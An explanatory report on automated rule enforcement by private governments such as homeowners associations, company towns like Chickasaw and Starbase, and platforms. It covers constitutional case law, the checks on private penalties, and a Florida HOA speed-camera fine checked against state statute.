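# Automated rule enforcement by private governments: homeowners associations, condominium boards, company towns and platforms

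## Private governments and the five checks on their penalties

Automated enforcement by private governments is the use of machines to detect, and sometimes punish, violations of rules made by a private body. For example, a camera on a private road in a housing development records a car at 34 miles an hour where the limit is 25. Software reads the license plate and matches it to a list of residents, and the homeowners association (HOA) sends the car's owner a letter demanding $100. The HOA is a private corporation that runs the development, and every property owner there usually has to belong to it. No police officer is involved, and no judge reviews the case unless the car's owner goes to court.

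### What makes a private body a government

Most people keep the word "government" for the state. In two companion lectures from 2015, *When the Market Was “Left”* and *Private Government*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson applies it wherever some people can give orders to others and back them with sanctions. In this report, a private government is a private body that sets rules for people who live, work or trade in a space it controls, and penalizes breaches. Anderson's definition also requires that the governed have little or no say in how the body runs, which she treats as a matter of degree.

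Her extra condition matters for associations because a board can answer to some residents and not others. Owners elect an HOA's board, but tenants often have no vote. A renter writing in Nonprofit Quarterly describes paying HOA dues through the landlord and then watching on a livestream as the owners fought over their board. The dispute began when cameras went up overnight at the neighborhood pool. Two of the five board members objected, asking who would have access to the footage and why nobody had consulted the residents. Some associations do let tenants vote. In a 1995 book review for the Cato Institute's journal, Fred Foldvary cited Reston, Virginia, and Columbia, Maryland, as examples.

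Ownership differs too. In an HOA, each member owns a house and lot, and the association owns the roads, pools and drains. In a condominium, the unit owners own the whole building in common, and each separately owns what the political scientist Evan McKenzie (2016), in *Rethinking Residential Private Government in the US*, describes as the airspace inside the painted walls. In both, an owner who wants to leave has to sell. In a company town, one firm owns the houses and streets, nobody elects it, and a resident who leaves may give up a job as well as a home. A platform's users don't elect it either. They can close an account in a minute, but they may lose the contacts, purchases or earnings attached to it.

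Still, housing associations and digital platforms are similar enough that *Blind Refusal*, a 2026 study of how language models respond to people who want help getting around rules, puts them in the same catalog of rule-making authorities. Both write rules, watch for breaches and impose penalties.

### How many people live under associations

The Foundation for Community Association Research's *2025 U.S. National and State Statistical Review* (2026) estimates that the United States had 373,000 community associations in 2025, with 29.6 million homes and 78.1 million residents. In 1970 it had 10,000 associations with 2.1 million residents. About 60 percent of associations are HOAs. Most of the rest are condominiums, and a few are cooperatives, whose residents own shares in the building and lease their units from it. The Community Associations Institute, a trade association tied to the foundation,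 gives a figure of 390,000 in its mid-2026 review of state legislation and does not explain the difference.

The foundation also reports that 35.2 percent of US housing is in associations, which looks too high if "housing" means every home. McKenzie put the total stock at 133.8 million homes in 2014, and 29.6 million is 22 percent of that. A share of 35.2 percent implies a total of about 84 million, which is close to the number of owner-occupied homes. The best official check is the U.S. Census Bureau's *Condo or Homeowners Association Fees Topped $500 Monthly* (2025), which reports that 21.6 million of 86.6 million owner households, or a quarter, paid a condo or HOA fee in 2024. That count leaves out tenants.

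Volunteers do most of the governing. The Foundation for Community Association Research counts about 2.6 million board and committee members, who give 102.6 million hours a year, or roughly 40 hours each. Many fines have probably never been issued because volunteers have so little time to patrol the streets, a limit that cameras remove.

### From detection to appeal

Enforcement has five steps. Someone detects a possible breach, identifies the person responsible, decides whether a breach took place, imposes the penalty, and reviews the decision if the person objects. A private government can automate any of these steps, and its choice of which to automate matters a good deal.

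If a private government automates only detection, the machine produces a flag, a report that a breach may have occurred, and a person handles the remaining steps. Flags can be wrong more often than the accuracy of the equipment suggests. Suppose 10,000 cars pass a speed camera in a month and 200 are speeding. The system catches all 200 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,800. That makes 98 false flags out of 298, so about one in three flagged drivers wasn't speeding. Someone who checks the footage can dismiss most of the false flags in an afternoon. Identification can also go wrong, because a license plate identifies the car's owner, who may have lent the car to someone else.

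If the software also decides the cases, the 98 mistakes become 98 fines. The people fined, rather than the association, then have to find the mistakes, and some will pay the $100 because that is easier than disputing it. If software also decides the appeal, using the same footage and the same model, it will tend to repeat the mistake, and a person could go through the entire process without another human looking at the case.

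*Content Moderation Futures* (2025) describes platforms as combining automated tools with human labor and outsourcing much of that labor to contractors in lower-wage countries.

### Where the legal limits come from

Constitutional rights usually don't apply to private governments, though most Americans would turn to them. Nearly all of these rights restrain only state action, meaning conduct attributable to government. They generally don't stop a private board from forbidding political signs or fining an owner without a hearing, although the Supreme Court did apply the First Amendment to a company-owned town in *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946).

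Instead, contract and property law mainly govern these bodies. The basic instrument is the covenant, a promise recorded against a property that binds each later owner, even one who never read it. Korngold (2015), in *Private Regimes in the Public Sphere*, traces covenants back to developments such as Gramercy Park in New York, laid out in 1831. McKenzie notes that a modern set can run to a hundred pages or more. An association's governing documents also include bylaws and separate rules for parking, pets or pools. The developer's lawyers draft the main documents before anyone has moved in, and changing the covenants later commonly takes a vote of two-thirds of all owners. Courts read the documents as contracts, and in many states they defer to the board's judgment in applying them. A platform's terms of service serve the same purpose but attach to an account rather than to land.

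Legislatures can override private documents by statute, but they tend to do so for one kind of body at a time. In the 1990s Virginia's condominium act capped the penalty for breaking a rule at $10, according to Foldvary, who lived under it. A federal law stops associations from forbidding owners to fly the American flag. *Rethinking the Renter/Owner Divide in Private Governance* (Wiseman 2012) cites scholarship on the strange result that renters have no such guarantee. Neither law would help a courier locked out of her delivery app.

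### The five checks

Because the law comes in such different pieces, a comparison between a fined homeowner and a suspended courier needs questions that fit both.

| Check | Question | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Does the person learn which rule they broke, and by what act? | A notice that cites "community standards" and names no act |
| Evidence | Can the person see the photograph, log or message behind the charge? | A summary of it |
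| Human decision | Did someone with the power to drop the case look at it before the penalty took effect? | A clerk who mails out what the software decided |
| Independent review | Can the person go to a court, tribunal, regulator or certified body that the penalizing body does not control? | An internal appeal, in which the penalizing body reviews itself |
| Remedy | Can the reviewer get the money back or the account restored while it still matters? | A ruling that the penalizing body may ignore |

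An accountability gap exists when a penalty takes effect without one or more of these checks. A check can also exist on paper but be impractical to use. An HOA member can nearly always sue, so independent review exists. But McKenzie points out that in most states private litigation is the only remedy, and an owner who sues pays for her own lawyer and, through her dues, a share of the association's. Because of these costs, hardly anyone will sue over a $100 fine.

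The checks overlap with what Anderson lists under the rule of law: published rules, the same rules for everyone in similar circumstances, and due process before any sanction. She also notes that managers need some discretion to run a workplace, and that employers hire fewer people if dismissing someone takes too much procedure. An association faces a similar tradeoff, because its members would pay in dues for every hour a person spends checking flags.

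### Consent, exit and their critics

The debate over whether private bodies should fine people is older than camera enforcement. The economist Bryan Caplan makes the purest version of the case in favor in *Unanimity Forever*. A developer sells each house on condition that the buyer submits to the association and imposes the same terms on the next buyer. Every owner, past or future, has therefore agreed to belong, which is not true of every resident of any city.

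Korngold adds that people rely on the rules when they buy. Someone who paid extra for a street without mobile homes in the driveways has a fair complaint if a court excuses one neighbor from the rule. Owners can also vote the board out, or move. According to Sandy Ikeda's review of Robert Nelson's *Private Neighborhoods*, Nelson expects the threat of leaving to matter more as moving between private neighborhoods gets cheaper. Foldvary points out that a house outside an association is still subject to zoning and building codes, so nobody lives without restrictions.

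Residents mostly seem content. In a 2014 survey that Korngold cites, 64 percent of owners rated their experience positively and 26 percent were neutral. *Survey Finds More Than 8 in 10 Americans Living in Community Associations* (2026) reports similar results from the latest edition of the industry's regular poll, again by adding the neutral answers to the positive ones. The industry paid for both surveys, and they provide little information about the people who face enforcement. In the 2014 survey, 24 percent of respondents had had a significant disagreement with their association, and 36 percent of those were unhappy with the outcome, or about 9 percent of all respondents. Overall satisfaction could be high even if that group were treated badly.

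Critics begin by arguing that consent to these governments is weak. McKenzie observes that membership is automatic, yet the law treats it as voluntary. In his earlier book *Privatopia*, quoted in CNU's *The real problem with community associations*, he wrote that residents often fail to see the difference between a government founded on rights and one founded on restrictions. Similarly, few platform users can state a specific rule of the sites they use, according to *Content Moderation Futures*.

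Choice is also narrowing. The share of homes for sale with an HOA fee rose from 34.3 percent in 2019 to 43.6 percent in 2025, according to Realtor.com's *Nearly 44% of U.S. Homes for Sale Now Carry HOA Fees* (2026). The Foundation for Community Association Research gives a figure of 81 percent for homes sold in 2025, apparently counting only new construction. Korngold, who generally supports associations, concedes that a buyer may have no real choice where developers build only homes with associations, or where a city requires developers to set up an association before it approves a subdivision.

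Anderson disputes that the right to exit frees people from authority. She criticizes a 1972 paper by the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, which held that an employer has no more authority over a worker than a shopper has over a grocer, since either can walk away. She replies that by this reasoning Mussolini was not a dictator, because Italians could emigrate. A worker who quits also often loses more than the boss does. Anderson argues that "consent to an option within a set cannot justify the option set itself," and compares the worker's position to a wife's under coverture, the old law that gave a husband control of his wife's property and wages. Women agreed to marry, but the state had written the terms, and a right to divorce would not have made those terms fair.

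The argument fits company towns and work platforms well, since people there depend on the governing body for income and have no vote. It fits HOAs less well, because owners elect the board. Tenants are an awkward case for both camps. Wiseman points out that they live under rules much like an HOA's, with eviction as the penalty, and that scholars who object on behalf of owners rarely mention them, though she allows that tenants can leave more easily. On platforms, even elaborate appeal systems don't supply the missing consent. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) cites the legal scholar Rory Van Loo for the view that a corporation can adopt fair procedures and still lack authority derived from the people it governs.

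Cameras make the consent argument harder to sustain. An owner who bought in 2005 agreed to a limit of 25 miles an hour in a neighborhood where speeding would probably bring nothing worse than a remark from a neighbor. When the association installs a camera, the rule stays the same, but the chance of a fine goes from almost nothing to almost certain. Some courts would say that a buyer who accepted the rules also accepted the power to change them, as the Tennessee Supreme Court reasoned in a 2012 case that Korngold quotes. That reasoning supports new rules better than it supports cameras, since a board may be able to install a camera without amending anything.

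Even on Caplan's view, someone who freely agreed to a speed limit did not agree to pay for a misread plate. The only way to tell whether a fine is for speeding or results from a misread plate is to look at the evidence.

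## Company towns, from Chickasaw, Alabama to Starbase, Texas

If the Constitution bound homeowners associations, an owner who thinks a camera misread her plate could insist on a fair hearing, because a government that takes someone's money owes them one. Courts have nearly always refused to apply the Constitution to private bodies. The main exception is the company town that runs the services a city would. In 1946 the Supreme Court held that such a town had to respect free speech. The Court has never overruled that decision, but it has refused to extend it to shopping malls or cable channels, and lower courts have refused to extend it to websites.

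### A sidewalk in Chickasaw

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946) came from Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile. The Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned the whole town, including its houses, streets, sewers and a "business block" of shops with a post office. It also paid the town's policeman, a county sheriff's deputy. A public highway ran thirty feet from the shops, and a stranger could not have told where the company's land began.

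Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, stood on the sidewalk near the post office and offered people religious literature. Notices in the stores forbade soliciting without the company's written permission. Marsh learned that she needed a permit and would not get one. When she refused to leave, the deputy arrested her, and an Alabama court convicted her under a law against staying on someone's property after a warning.

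Alabama argued that the company could control people in Chickasaw as a homeowner controls guests. Justice Hugo Black, who wrote for the majority in a 5–3 decision, started from the law on ordinary cities, which could not ban leaflets from their sidewalks or require a permit to hand them out that an official could refuse at will. Black added that residents who together owned every house, store and street could not have set up a municipal government with the power to pass such a ban, and that Chickasaw differed only in that a single company held the title.

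Black did not think that was enough. "Ownership does not always mean absolute dominion," he wrote, and an owner who opens property to the public for his own benefit loses some control over it. The owners of private toll bridges, ferries and railroads already had to accept limits that a farmer did not. Black also wrote that people in company towns had to make decisions about their community and country like other citizens, and needed uncensored information to do it. He cited a federal report which found that about half of the country's soft-coal miners, and almost 80 percent of those in West Virginia, lived in company houses in 1922–23.

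Justice Stanley Reed dissented, joined by two colleagues. He pointed out that Marsh could have handed out the same literature on the public highway, and that an owner may let in shoppers without having to let in preachers. No earlier case had given anyone a right to practice religion on private land against the owner's wishes. Reed conceded that company rules were "sometimes galling to the employees," but he wanted legislatures to deal with them, or the employees and the company to settle the matter. He also foresaw that the Court might later confine the ruling to company towns.

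Even on its broadest reading, *Marsh* would be an awkward precedent for someone contesting an automated fine. A deputy had arrested Marsh and a state court had punished her, so the government was already involved, but a company can mail out a fine or decline to renew a lease without involving the government. Black also ruled only on speech and religion, and did not say whether the company would have owed Marsh a hearing if it had penalized her itself. Still, a court that treats a company as the government for one constitutional right has a good reason to do so for others.

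### Why malls and platforms fell outside the rule

For a while the rule seemed likely to expand. In the *Logan Valley* case of 1968, the Court let a union picket a store inside a Pennsylvania shopping center because it considered the center equivalent to Chickasaw's business block. Black himself dissented because the center had no homes, sewage plant or post office, and he thought a business district alone did not make a town. Four years later, in *Lloyd v. Tanner*, the Court ruled against five young people who had handed out leaflets about the Vietnam War in a mall in Portland, Oregon. Justice Thurgood Marshall noted in dissent that the city had given the mall's private guards full police powers, but the majority saw no resemblance to a company town.

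In *Hudgens v. NLRB* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect picketing inside a privately owned mall. Striking warehouse workers from the Butler Shoe Company had picketed one of its stores in a mall near Atlanta, and the mall's manager had threatened them with arrest. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that *Logan Valley* had not survived *Lloyd*, and that the guarantee of free expression had "no part to play" in the dispute. After the ruling, *Marsh* applied only to an owner who performed "the full spectrum of municipal powers."

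The strikers still had a claim under federal labor law, so Stewart sent their case back to the National Labor Relations Board, which had to weigh their statutory right to organize against the mall owner's property rights. Congress had passed no similar law for people handing out leaflets about Vietnam.

*Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) is closer to a modern account suspension. Two producers made a film about how Manhattan Neighborhood Network, the private nonprofit that ran the borough's public access cable channels, had allegedly neglected East Harlem. The network aired the film, received complaints about it, and temporarily suspended one of the producers. After another dispute, it suspended both from all its services. They sued under the First Amendment. Their argument looked good because New York City had chosen the network to run the channels, and state rules required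 it to offer free airtime, first come, first served.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh rejected the claim. A private body can count as part of the government if it performs a function that traditionally only government has performed, and he stressed that very few functions qualify. Running elections and operating a company town do, but supplying electricity and resolving private disputes do not. Running public access channels did not qualify because cable companies, churches, schools and libraries had all done it. If hosting speech were enough, Kavanaugh argued, a grocery store with a bulletin board would have to accept every notice or take the board down.

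The vote was 5–4, according to Ballotpedia's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck*, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote the dissent. The dissenters argued that the city had an interest in the channels and that the network managed them on the city's behalf. Kavanaugh replied that the city neither owned nor leased them. He left open whether the producers could sue under state law or for breach of contract.

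Eight months later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied *Halleck* to YouTube. PragerU, a conservative media organization, had sued because YouTube tagged several dozen of its videos, which hid them from anyone using an optional filter called Restricted Mode. The judges held that YouTube was a private forum despite its ubiquity, according to Justia's summary of *Prager University v. Google LLC* (2020). PragerU had quoted Black's line about owners who open their property to the public. The judges answered, in a passage reproduced on Reason's legal blog, that YouTube "merely operates a platform for user-generated video content" and does not perform a town's functions.

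PragerU also pointed out that a YouTube executive had described the site to Congress as a neutral public forum. The judges replied that a company cannot opt in to the First Amendment by describing itself that way. In *YouTube Isn't a State Actor (DUH)*, the law professor Eric Goldman considers the theory farcical and lists many earlier cases in which similar claims failed, some more than a decade old. He also warns that treating platforms as state actors would greatly expand government control over speech, because courts would decide what a site must carry.

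This line of cases depends on what a private body does and very little on how much people need it. Anderson's broader definition of private government would include a platform that can cut off a seller's only income, but the constitutional test gives that seller no more protection than someone who watches a video once a month. A test based on dependence would be fairer to such sellers, but it would be hard to limit, because many people also depend on a church, a newspaper or a professional association, all of which have their own free speech rights.

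### Associations and the New Jersey exception

An HOA performs more of a city's functions than YouTube does. It owns roads and drains, and some associations hire guards. But it usually relies on public police, schools and courts, so it falls well short of the full spectrum of municipal powers. Gated associations are among the least likely to count as company towns, because Black's reasoning depended on Chickasaw being open to the public. Black's example of residents who jointly own every street resembles an HOA, but the owners he imagined then set up a public government, which an association never does.

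Owners can also argue from *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948). White neighbors in St. Louis asked a court to enforce a covenant against Black residents and keep the Shelley family out of a house they had bought. The Supreme Court held that the covenant alone violated no constitutional right, because it was a private agreement, but that a court order enforcing it was an act of the state and denied the family equal protection of the laws.

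Taken literally, the reasoning in *Shelley* would cover every covenant, and an association often needs a court to collect a disputed fine from an owner who refuses to pay. But the same reasoning would make it censorship for a host to call the police on a rude guest, because the police would be enforcing the host's opinion of what the guest said. Judges have mostly avoided that result by confining *Shelley* to racial discrimination. The argument also would not help the many people who simply pay, since no court orders them to do anything.

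State constitutions can protect speech more broadly than the federal one. New Jersey's says that every person may speak freely, and the state's courts had ruled that some private owners, including a university and large shopping malls, must respect this right. Residents of Twin Rivers, a development of about 10,000 people in East Windsor, tried to extend that requirement to their homeowners association. They objected to its limits on signs, its terms for renting the community room and its control of the community newspaper.

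Residents who challenged their association's speech restrictions lost in *Committee for a Better Twin Rivers v. Twin Rivers Homeowners' Association* (2007). The New Jersey Supreme Court considered the property's normal use, how far the owner had invited the public in, and how the speech related to the property's uses. Twin Rivers was mainly residential and had not invited the general public in. Its restrictions were also mild, since owners could still put one sign in a window and another in the flower bed by the house. The court added that members could vote the board out and challenge unreasonable rules under ordinary law.

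Seven years later, a resident won in *Dublirer v. 2000 Linwood Avenue Owners* (2014). Robert Dublirer lived in a high-rise cooperative in Fort Lee, was thinking of running for its board, and wanted to slip leaflets under his neighbors' doors. A house rule banned this without the board's permission, although the board had distributed its own material criticizing its opponents. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that the ban violated his right to free speech, but that the building could still regulate when and how people leafleted.

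The two results are compatible because Twin Rivers had limited its residents' signs, whereas the Fort Lee board had barred a critic from the most practical way to reach voters and used that method itself. *Dublirer* would therefore help an owner who campaigns against a new camera system, but it wouldn't get her the footage used to fine her. Few other states' courts read their constitutions the way New Jersey's do.

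### How Starbase became a city

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has a launch site at Starbase, near Brownsville on the Texas coast. The company's employees turned Starbase into a city, whereas Gulf Shipbuilding governed Chickasaw as its landowner. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that several employees petitioned in December 2024 for an election, and that the county's top elected official approved it two months later. They chose a form of municipality that Texas reserves for places with 200 to 5,000 residents on less than two square miles. A mayor and two commissioners run the city.

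On May 3, 2025, 212 of 283 eligible voters chose to incorporate Starbase as a city, and 6 voted against. Most of those eligible were SpaceX employees or their relatives, and the company owned nearly all the housing (Port Isabel-South Padre Press, *Starbase officially becomes city, as SpaceX eyes expanded control and launch activity*, 2025). The county certified the result on May 20 (KERA News, *City of Starbase becomes official at Elon Musk's SpaceX rocket site*, 2025). Ten days later, the new commission met to approve a request for a $1.55 million loan from SpaceX to fund the city until taxes came in (The Texas Tribune, *Starbase, Texas' newest city, has liftoff*, 2025).

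Two of the three members of Starbase's city commission work for SpaceX. The City of Starbase's *City Commission* page lists the mayor, Bobby Peden, as the company's vice president for Texas test and launch, and commissioner Jordan Buss as its senior director for environment, health and safety. The third member, Lois Wallace, runs clinical trials for a pharmaceutical company. Greenwood (2026) reported in *SpaceX seeks tax break from Texas city, led by SpaceX executives* that the commission is due to consider a property tax break for a $24 billion SpaceX data center and gas-fired power plant on December 9, 2026. Texas law normally requires local officials with a substantial interest in a business to disclose it and abstain from votes on that business. They may still vote if a majority of the body has filed similar disclosures, which on this commission would take two members.

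Starbase is also setting up its own police department. In September 2026 it advertised for six police officers and two sergeants to patrol in Tesla Cybertrucks (Putman, 2026, *Starbase, home to SpaceX, launches hiring for new police department*). The Texas Municipal League's *City of Starbase* entry gives a population of 550, so there would be one officer for every 69 residents. The ratio would be much lower if workers were counted, since SpaceX told the county that it employed or contracted more than 3,400 people at the site by 2024.

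A plan for a municipal court came before Starbase's commission in February 2026. The mayor would act as judge until the city appointed one (O'Kane, 2026, *SpaceX’s Starbase city is getting its own court*). In September, the city was still looking for a part-time judge, clerk and prosecutor (Koithan, 2026, *Elon Musk's Texas city Starbase staffing up to build its own government*).

Legally, Starbase is still a public government. It uses powers granted by the state, so the Fourteenth Amendment, which applies most of the Bill of Rights to the states, binds it regardless of who employs its voters, and nobody has to prove that it resembles Chickasaw. If its police search a car without a lawful reason, the driver can sue the officers and sometimes the city. The commission must also hold a public meeting at least once a month and open its records on request, as The Texas Tribune's *Starbase, the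 SpaceX site, is likely Texas’ next city. What happens next?* (2025) explained before the vote.

The Constitution also limits who can sit as a judge. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the Supreme Court overturned traffic fines imposed by an Ohio mayor because he was responsible for the village's finances and fines supplied a large part of its income. If Peden had to try someone accused of trespassing on SpaceX land, his conflict of interest would be different, but the defendant could make a similar argument.

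State law adds limits that apply only to public bodies. Texas forbids its cities to use automated cameras to enforce speed limits on their streets, so Starbase can't mail out speeding tickets from a camera. The statute covers only municipalities and does not stop a company or an association from putting the same camera on a road it owns.

Becoming a city also gave the people who run Starbase powers that a landowner lacks. SpaceX used to ask the county to close the public beach and its only access road for launches and tests, and the county usually agreed. In 2025 the legislature moved that power to a state commission, which gave Starbase almost unilateral authority over closures, according to Planning Magazine. Objectors can at least challenge the arrangement as an act of government, and it was under review at the Texas Supreme Court in early 2026.

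SpaceX remains a private employer and landlord. Incorporation has probably made it harder to use *Marsh* against the company, because the city is taking on the policing and court work that a resident would need to show SpaceX was doing. The lease would govern a SpaceX rule about what tenants may post on their doors.

### Housing that comes with the job

Most employer housing is a dormitory, a row of trailers or a labor camp, often behind a fence, with no mayor or shops. The closest Supreme Court case on such housing is *Tucker v. Texas*, decided on the same day as *Marsh* and with the same result. It concerned a village for defense workers, but the federal government owned that village and anyone could walk in.

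Data center construction now brings thousands of workers to remote sites. Wilkins (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, writes in *Major Data Center Developer Rents Floating Prison Barge* that Nscale, a British developer, has rented a barge that once held detained migrants and plans to house workers on it in Glomfjord, Norway. The barge has 500 cots, and the village has about 1,000 residents. Norwegian labor inspectors had found that some of Nscale's personnel records gave only a worker's first name, which would make it hard for that worker to prove a claim in a dispute.

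*Electrocutions, Intimidation and Wage Theft Haunt Europe's Data Center Workers* (McNamara and Daalder, 2026) reports on a five-month investigation of data center sites in several countries. It describes squalid housing, unpaid wages, workers who feared dismissal and managers who used intimidation to control them. Unions in seven countries said they had trouble getting onto some sites to speak with workers. An electrical tester employed week by week at a Google site in Belgium said he accepted a last job at the end of a long shift because others had lost their jobs for refusing. A live cable burned him badly. He has repeatedly asked Google and his recruitment agency for the accident report but has not received it.

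The agency told the reporters their claims were incorrect, and Google said it requires its suppliers to follow labor law. Belgium's labor inspectorate closed its inquiry without finding wrongdoing, though the tester says inspectors never interviewed him.

In both articles, supervisors control workers through their power to end contracts, which the workers know they have. Neither article describes cameras, badge records or conduct scores that lead to penalties. This is only weak evidence that automated penalties are rare, because the reporters were mainly looking into injuries, pay and housing, and outsiders have so much trouble getting in. The equipment would be simple. A badge that opens both the site gate and the dormitory door also records when a worker comes home, and an employer could cancel it for both at once.

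What happens to the worker's housing then depends largely on whether he is legally a tenant. A tenant can normally stay until a court orders him out. Someone who occupies a room only because of his job may be a licensee, who has only permission to be there, and that permission can end with the job. Reed called the residents of company towns licensees in his *Marsh* dissent.

In *Vasquez v. Glassboro Service Association* (1980), a farm labor service had fired a migrant worker and refused to let him stay in its barracks for one more night. The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed that he was not a tenant. But it held that his contract was unfair because it gave him no reasonable time to find other shelter, and that an employer had to go to court to remove a worker who would not leave. Nine years earlier, in *State v. Shack*, the same court had thrown out the trespass convictions of a lawyer and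 a health worker who had visited migrant workers at a farm camp against the farmer's wishes. It relied on state property law and did not need to decide whether the camp was a company town. Employers in other states may face fewer limits, since the line between tenant and licensee varies by state.

### Three residents

Suppose that a resident of Chickasaw is arrested in 1946 for handing out leaflets, and that a Starbase police officer stops a resident for speeding in 2027. Suppose also that a worker in an American construction camp loses his job and his bunk because a badge log wrongly shows that he broke a curfew, when someone else had borrowed his badge.

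| Check | Chickasaw leafleter | Starbase driver | Camp worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | The criminal charge names the act | The ticket names the offense | Often none, since most US employers can dismiss without giving one |
| Evidence | The prosecutor has to present it in court | The prosecutor has to present it in court | Usually no right to see the log without suing |
| Human decision | A deputy and a judge | An officer, a prosecutor and a judge | A supervisor, who may only read the log |
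| Independent review | State courts, then the Supreme Court | A judge the city appoints, then the county courts | A court may review the eviction, but seldom the dismissal |
| Remedy | The conviction falls, but the company can still end the lease | The court cancels the fine | Perhaps more time to move out |

Texas gives a driver who loses in Starbase's municipal court an entirely new trial at the county level, before a judge whom SpaceX's employees did not choose. The exception is if the city sets up a more formal kind of court.

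If she works for SpaceX and rents from it, though, she can also end up in the camp worker's position. She could contest a $100 ticket in two courts, but if the company dismissed her over a faulty badge record, she would probably never see the record, and she could also lose her home if her lease depended on her job.

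## Speed cameras and private fines at Laurel Oak, Florida

Laurel Oak is a gated development of 406 homes around a golf course in Sarasota County, Florida. Its homeowners association runs the speed camera and sets the fines, and the association's board appoints the committee that hears objections. A driver ticketed for speeding in Starbase, by contrast, can take the case before two judges. Florida regulates homeowners association fines in enough detail that a driver can check most of a demand for payment against the statute.

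### From the camera to the mailbox

In late February 2025, a camera in Laurel Oak recorded a Toyota hatchback at 39 miles an hour where the limit was 25. A letter from the association demanding $125 arrived within a month, according to Suncoast Searchlight's *HOA or Big Brother?* (2025). Laurel Oak's fines run from $75 to $200, and the top rate starts at 41 miles an hour, just two above the hatchback's recorded speed.

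The camera comes from Traffic Logix and uses Leddar, a sensor that sends out pulses of light and times their return. Light travels about 30 centimeters in a billionth of a second, so a pulse takes 200 billionths of a second to reach a car 30 meters away and come back. Repeated pulses show how quickly the distance shrinks. At 39 miles an hour, a car gets about 1.7 meters closer every tenth of a second, compared with 1.1 meters at 25.

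Another of the company's cameras, the *SafePace Guardian Cam*, relies on a radar sign. Radar waves that bounce off an approaching car come back at a higher frequency, and the shift equals the original frequency times twice the car's speed, divided by the speed of light. For a typical 24-gigahertz radar and a car at 39 miles an hour, the shift is about 2,800 hertz. The camera photographs any car above a speed that the customer chooses, stamps the speed on the picture and uploads it.

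Both methods are accurate when the equipment works properly. A roadside sensor measures the car's speed at an angle, so its reading is slightly low, which favors the driver. A badly calibrated unit or two cars in view at once can cause larger errors. Postville, Iowa, which uses cameras to enforce public traffic law, tells drivers that calibration is checked daily (City of Postville's *Frequently Asked Questions*). Florida's statute on association fines does not require calibration.

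The association still has to match the plate in the photograph to a name and address. *Neighborhood Speed Monitoring and Enforcement*, from the gate and visitor software company Proptia, describes one way to do this with Traffic Logix cameras. Proptia's software checks the plate against the association's own lists of residents, guests and contractors. A manager then approves or rejects each case, and the software sends notices for the approved ones. An association can also skip warnings and issue a violation notice for a first offense.

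Proptia advertises that its system "identifies who was driving," but a plate match can only show whose car it was or which household the visitor was visiting. The company also cautions that accuracy depends on keeping the plate lists current. Laurel Oak declined to comment to Suncoast Searchlight, and the article does not explain how the association found this driver's address or whether it uses Proptia.

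If a car isn't on any list, an association may not be able to look up its owner in the state's motor vehicle records, the way public camera programs such as Postville's do. The federal Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 forbids states to release an owner's name and address except for certain purposes. These include running a private toll road, notifying the owner of a towed car and investigating before a lawsuit, but not collecting an association's fines. An association could try the lawsuit exception, though its case would be weak if it never meant to sue. If it knowingly obtained someone's record for an improper purpose, that person could claim at least $2,500 in damages, which is 20 times the Laurel Oak fine.

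### Which parts of the $125 demand hold up

The speed limit itself is probably valid. Adams, a Florida association lawyer, explains in the column *HOA Can Penalize Speeding* that boards can generally set limits below the county's if the rule is reasonable. Most governing documents don't mention speeding, but most let the board make rules for residents' safety.

The amount of the fines is more doubtful. In the Florida Senate's published text, Section 720.305 of the Florida Statutes limits a fine to $100 per violation "unless otherwise provided in the governing documents." Suncoast Searchlight's article omits that exception, as does Hyman (2025), *Use of Cameras by HOAs to Catch Speeders is Growing Fast*, a column in which another association lawyer questions whether Laurel Oak's fines comply with the law.

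Florida counts only the recorded covenants, the articles of incorporation and the bylaws as governing documents for this purpose, according to the text in hopb.co's *Florida Homeowners’ Association Act*. The $125 fine is therefore lawful only if one of those three documents allows more than $100. A schedule of fines that the board adopted on its own would not be enough. Neither Suncoast Searchlight nor Hyman quotes Laurel Oak's documents, but covenants are public records, so a driver can look them up at the county.

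Before a Florida association can collect a fine, its board must propose the fine and give at least 14 days' written notice of a hearing, including the alleged violation and the hearing's date and place. If a majority of the committee approves the fine, the association must report the findings within seven days and then allow at least 30 days for payment. Payment is therefore not due until at least 44 days after the notice. Laurel Oak's letter could count as the notice if it gave the details of a hearing, but if it only asked for money, the driver did not yet owe anything.

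Suncoast Searchlight describes the hearing body as a neutral committee, "in this case a homeowner's board." If the directors heard the case, the hearing was invalid. The committee must have at least three members, and none may be an officer, director or employee of the association, or the spouse, parent, child or sibling of one. The board still appoints the members, so the hearing is an internal appeal, not an independent review. The committee can only confirm or reject the fine, so if it thinks the limit is $100, it can't lower a $125 fine and must reject it.

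This procedure limits automation. Software can flag the car, find the name and write the letter, but three people outside the board have to consider the case before the fine takes effect. Their review may be brief. A committee could confirm 50 fines in an evening if each file held a clear photograph and nobody came to object.

Florida courts have been strict about the notice period. In a case that reached the Florida District Court of Appeal (2017), an association gave a homeowner 13 days' notice instead of 14. The trial judge refused to let the association foreclose but awarded it money because he thought that was fair. The association ultimately collected no fines and had to pay the legal costs, according to Siegfried Rivera (2018), the law firm that publishes Hyman's column.

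A driver might also use a clause that bars a fine if the person "cured" the violation before the hearing, as by mowing an overgrown lawn. The driver could argue that slowing down cures speeding, so someone who has since stayed within 25 mph owes nothing. An association would reply that nobody can undo past speeding, and that the statute requires the notice to describe a cure only "if applicable." The association's reading is more likely to win, since the driver's would rule out nearly every fine for a first offense.

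### What happens if nobody pays

The Laurel Oak ticket warns only that failing to pay may "result in further (HOA) board action." It adds no points to a license and doesn't affect insurance. Suncoast Searchlight cites unnamed authorities who said the association could place a lien on a resident's property, but in Florida a fine of less than $1,000 can't become a lien, and Laurel Oak's maximum fine is $200.

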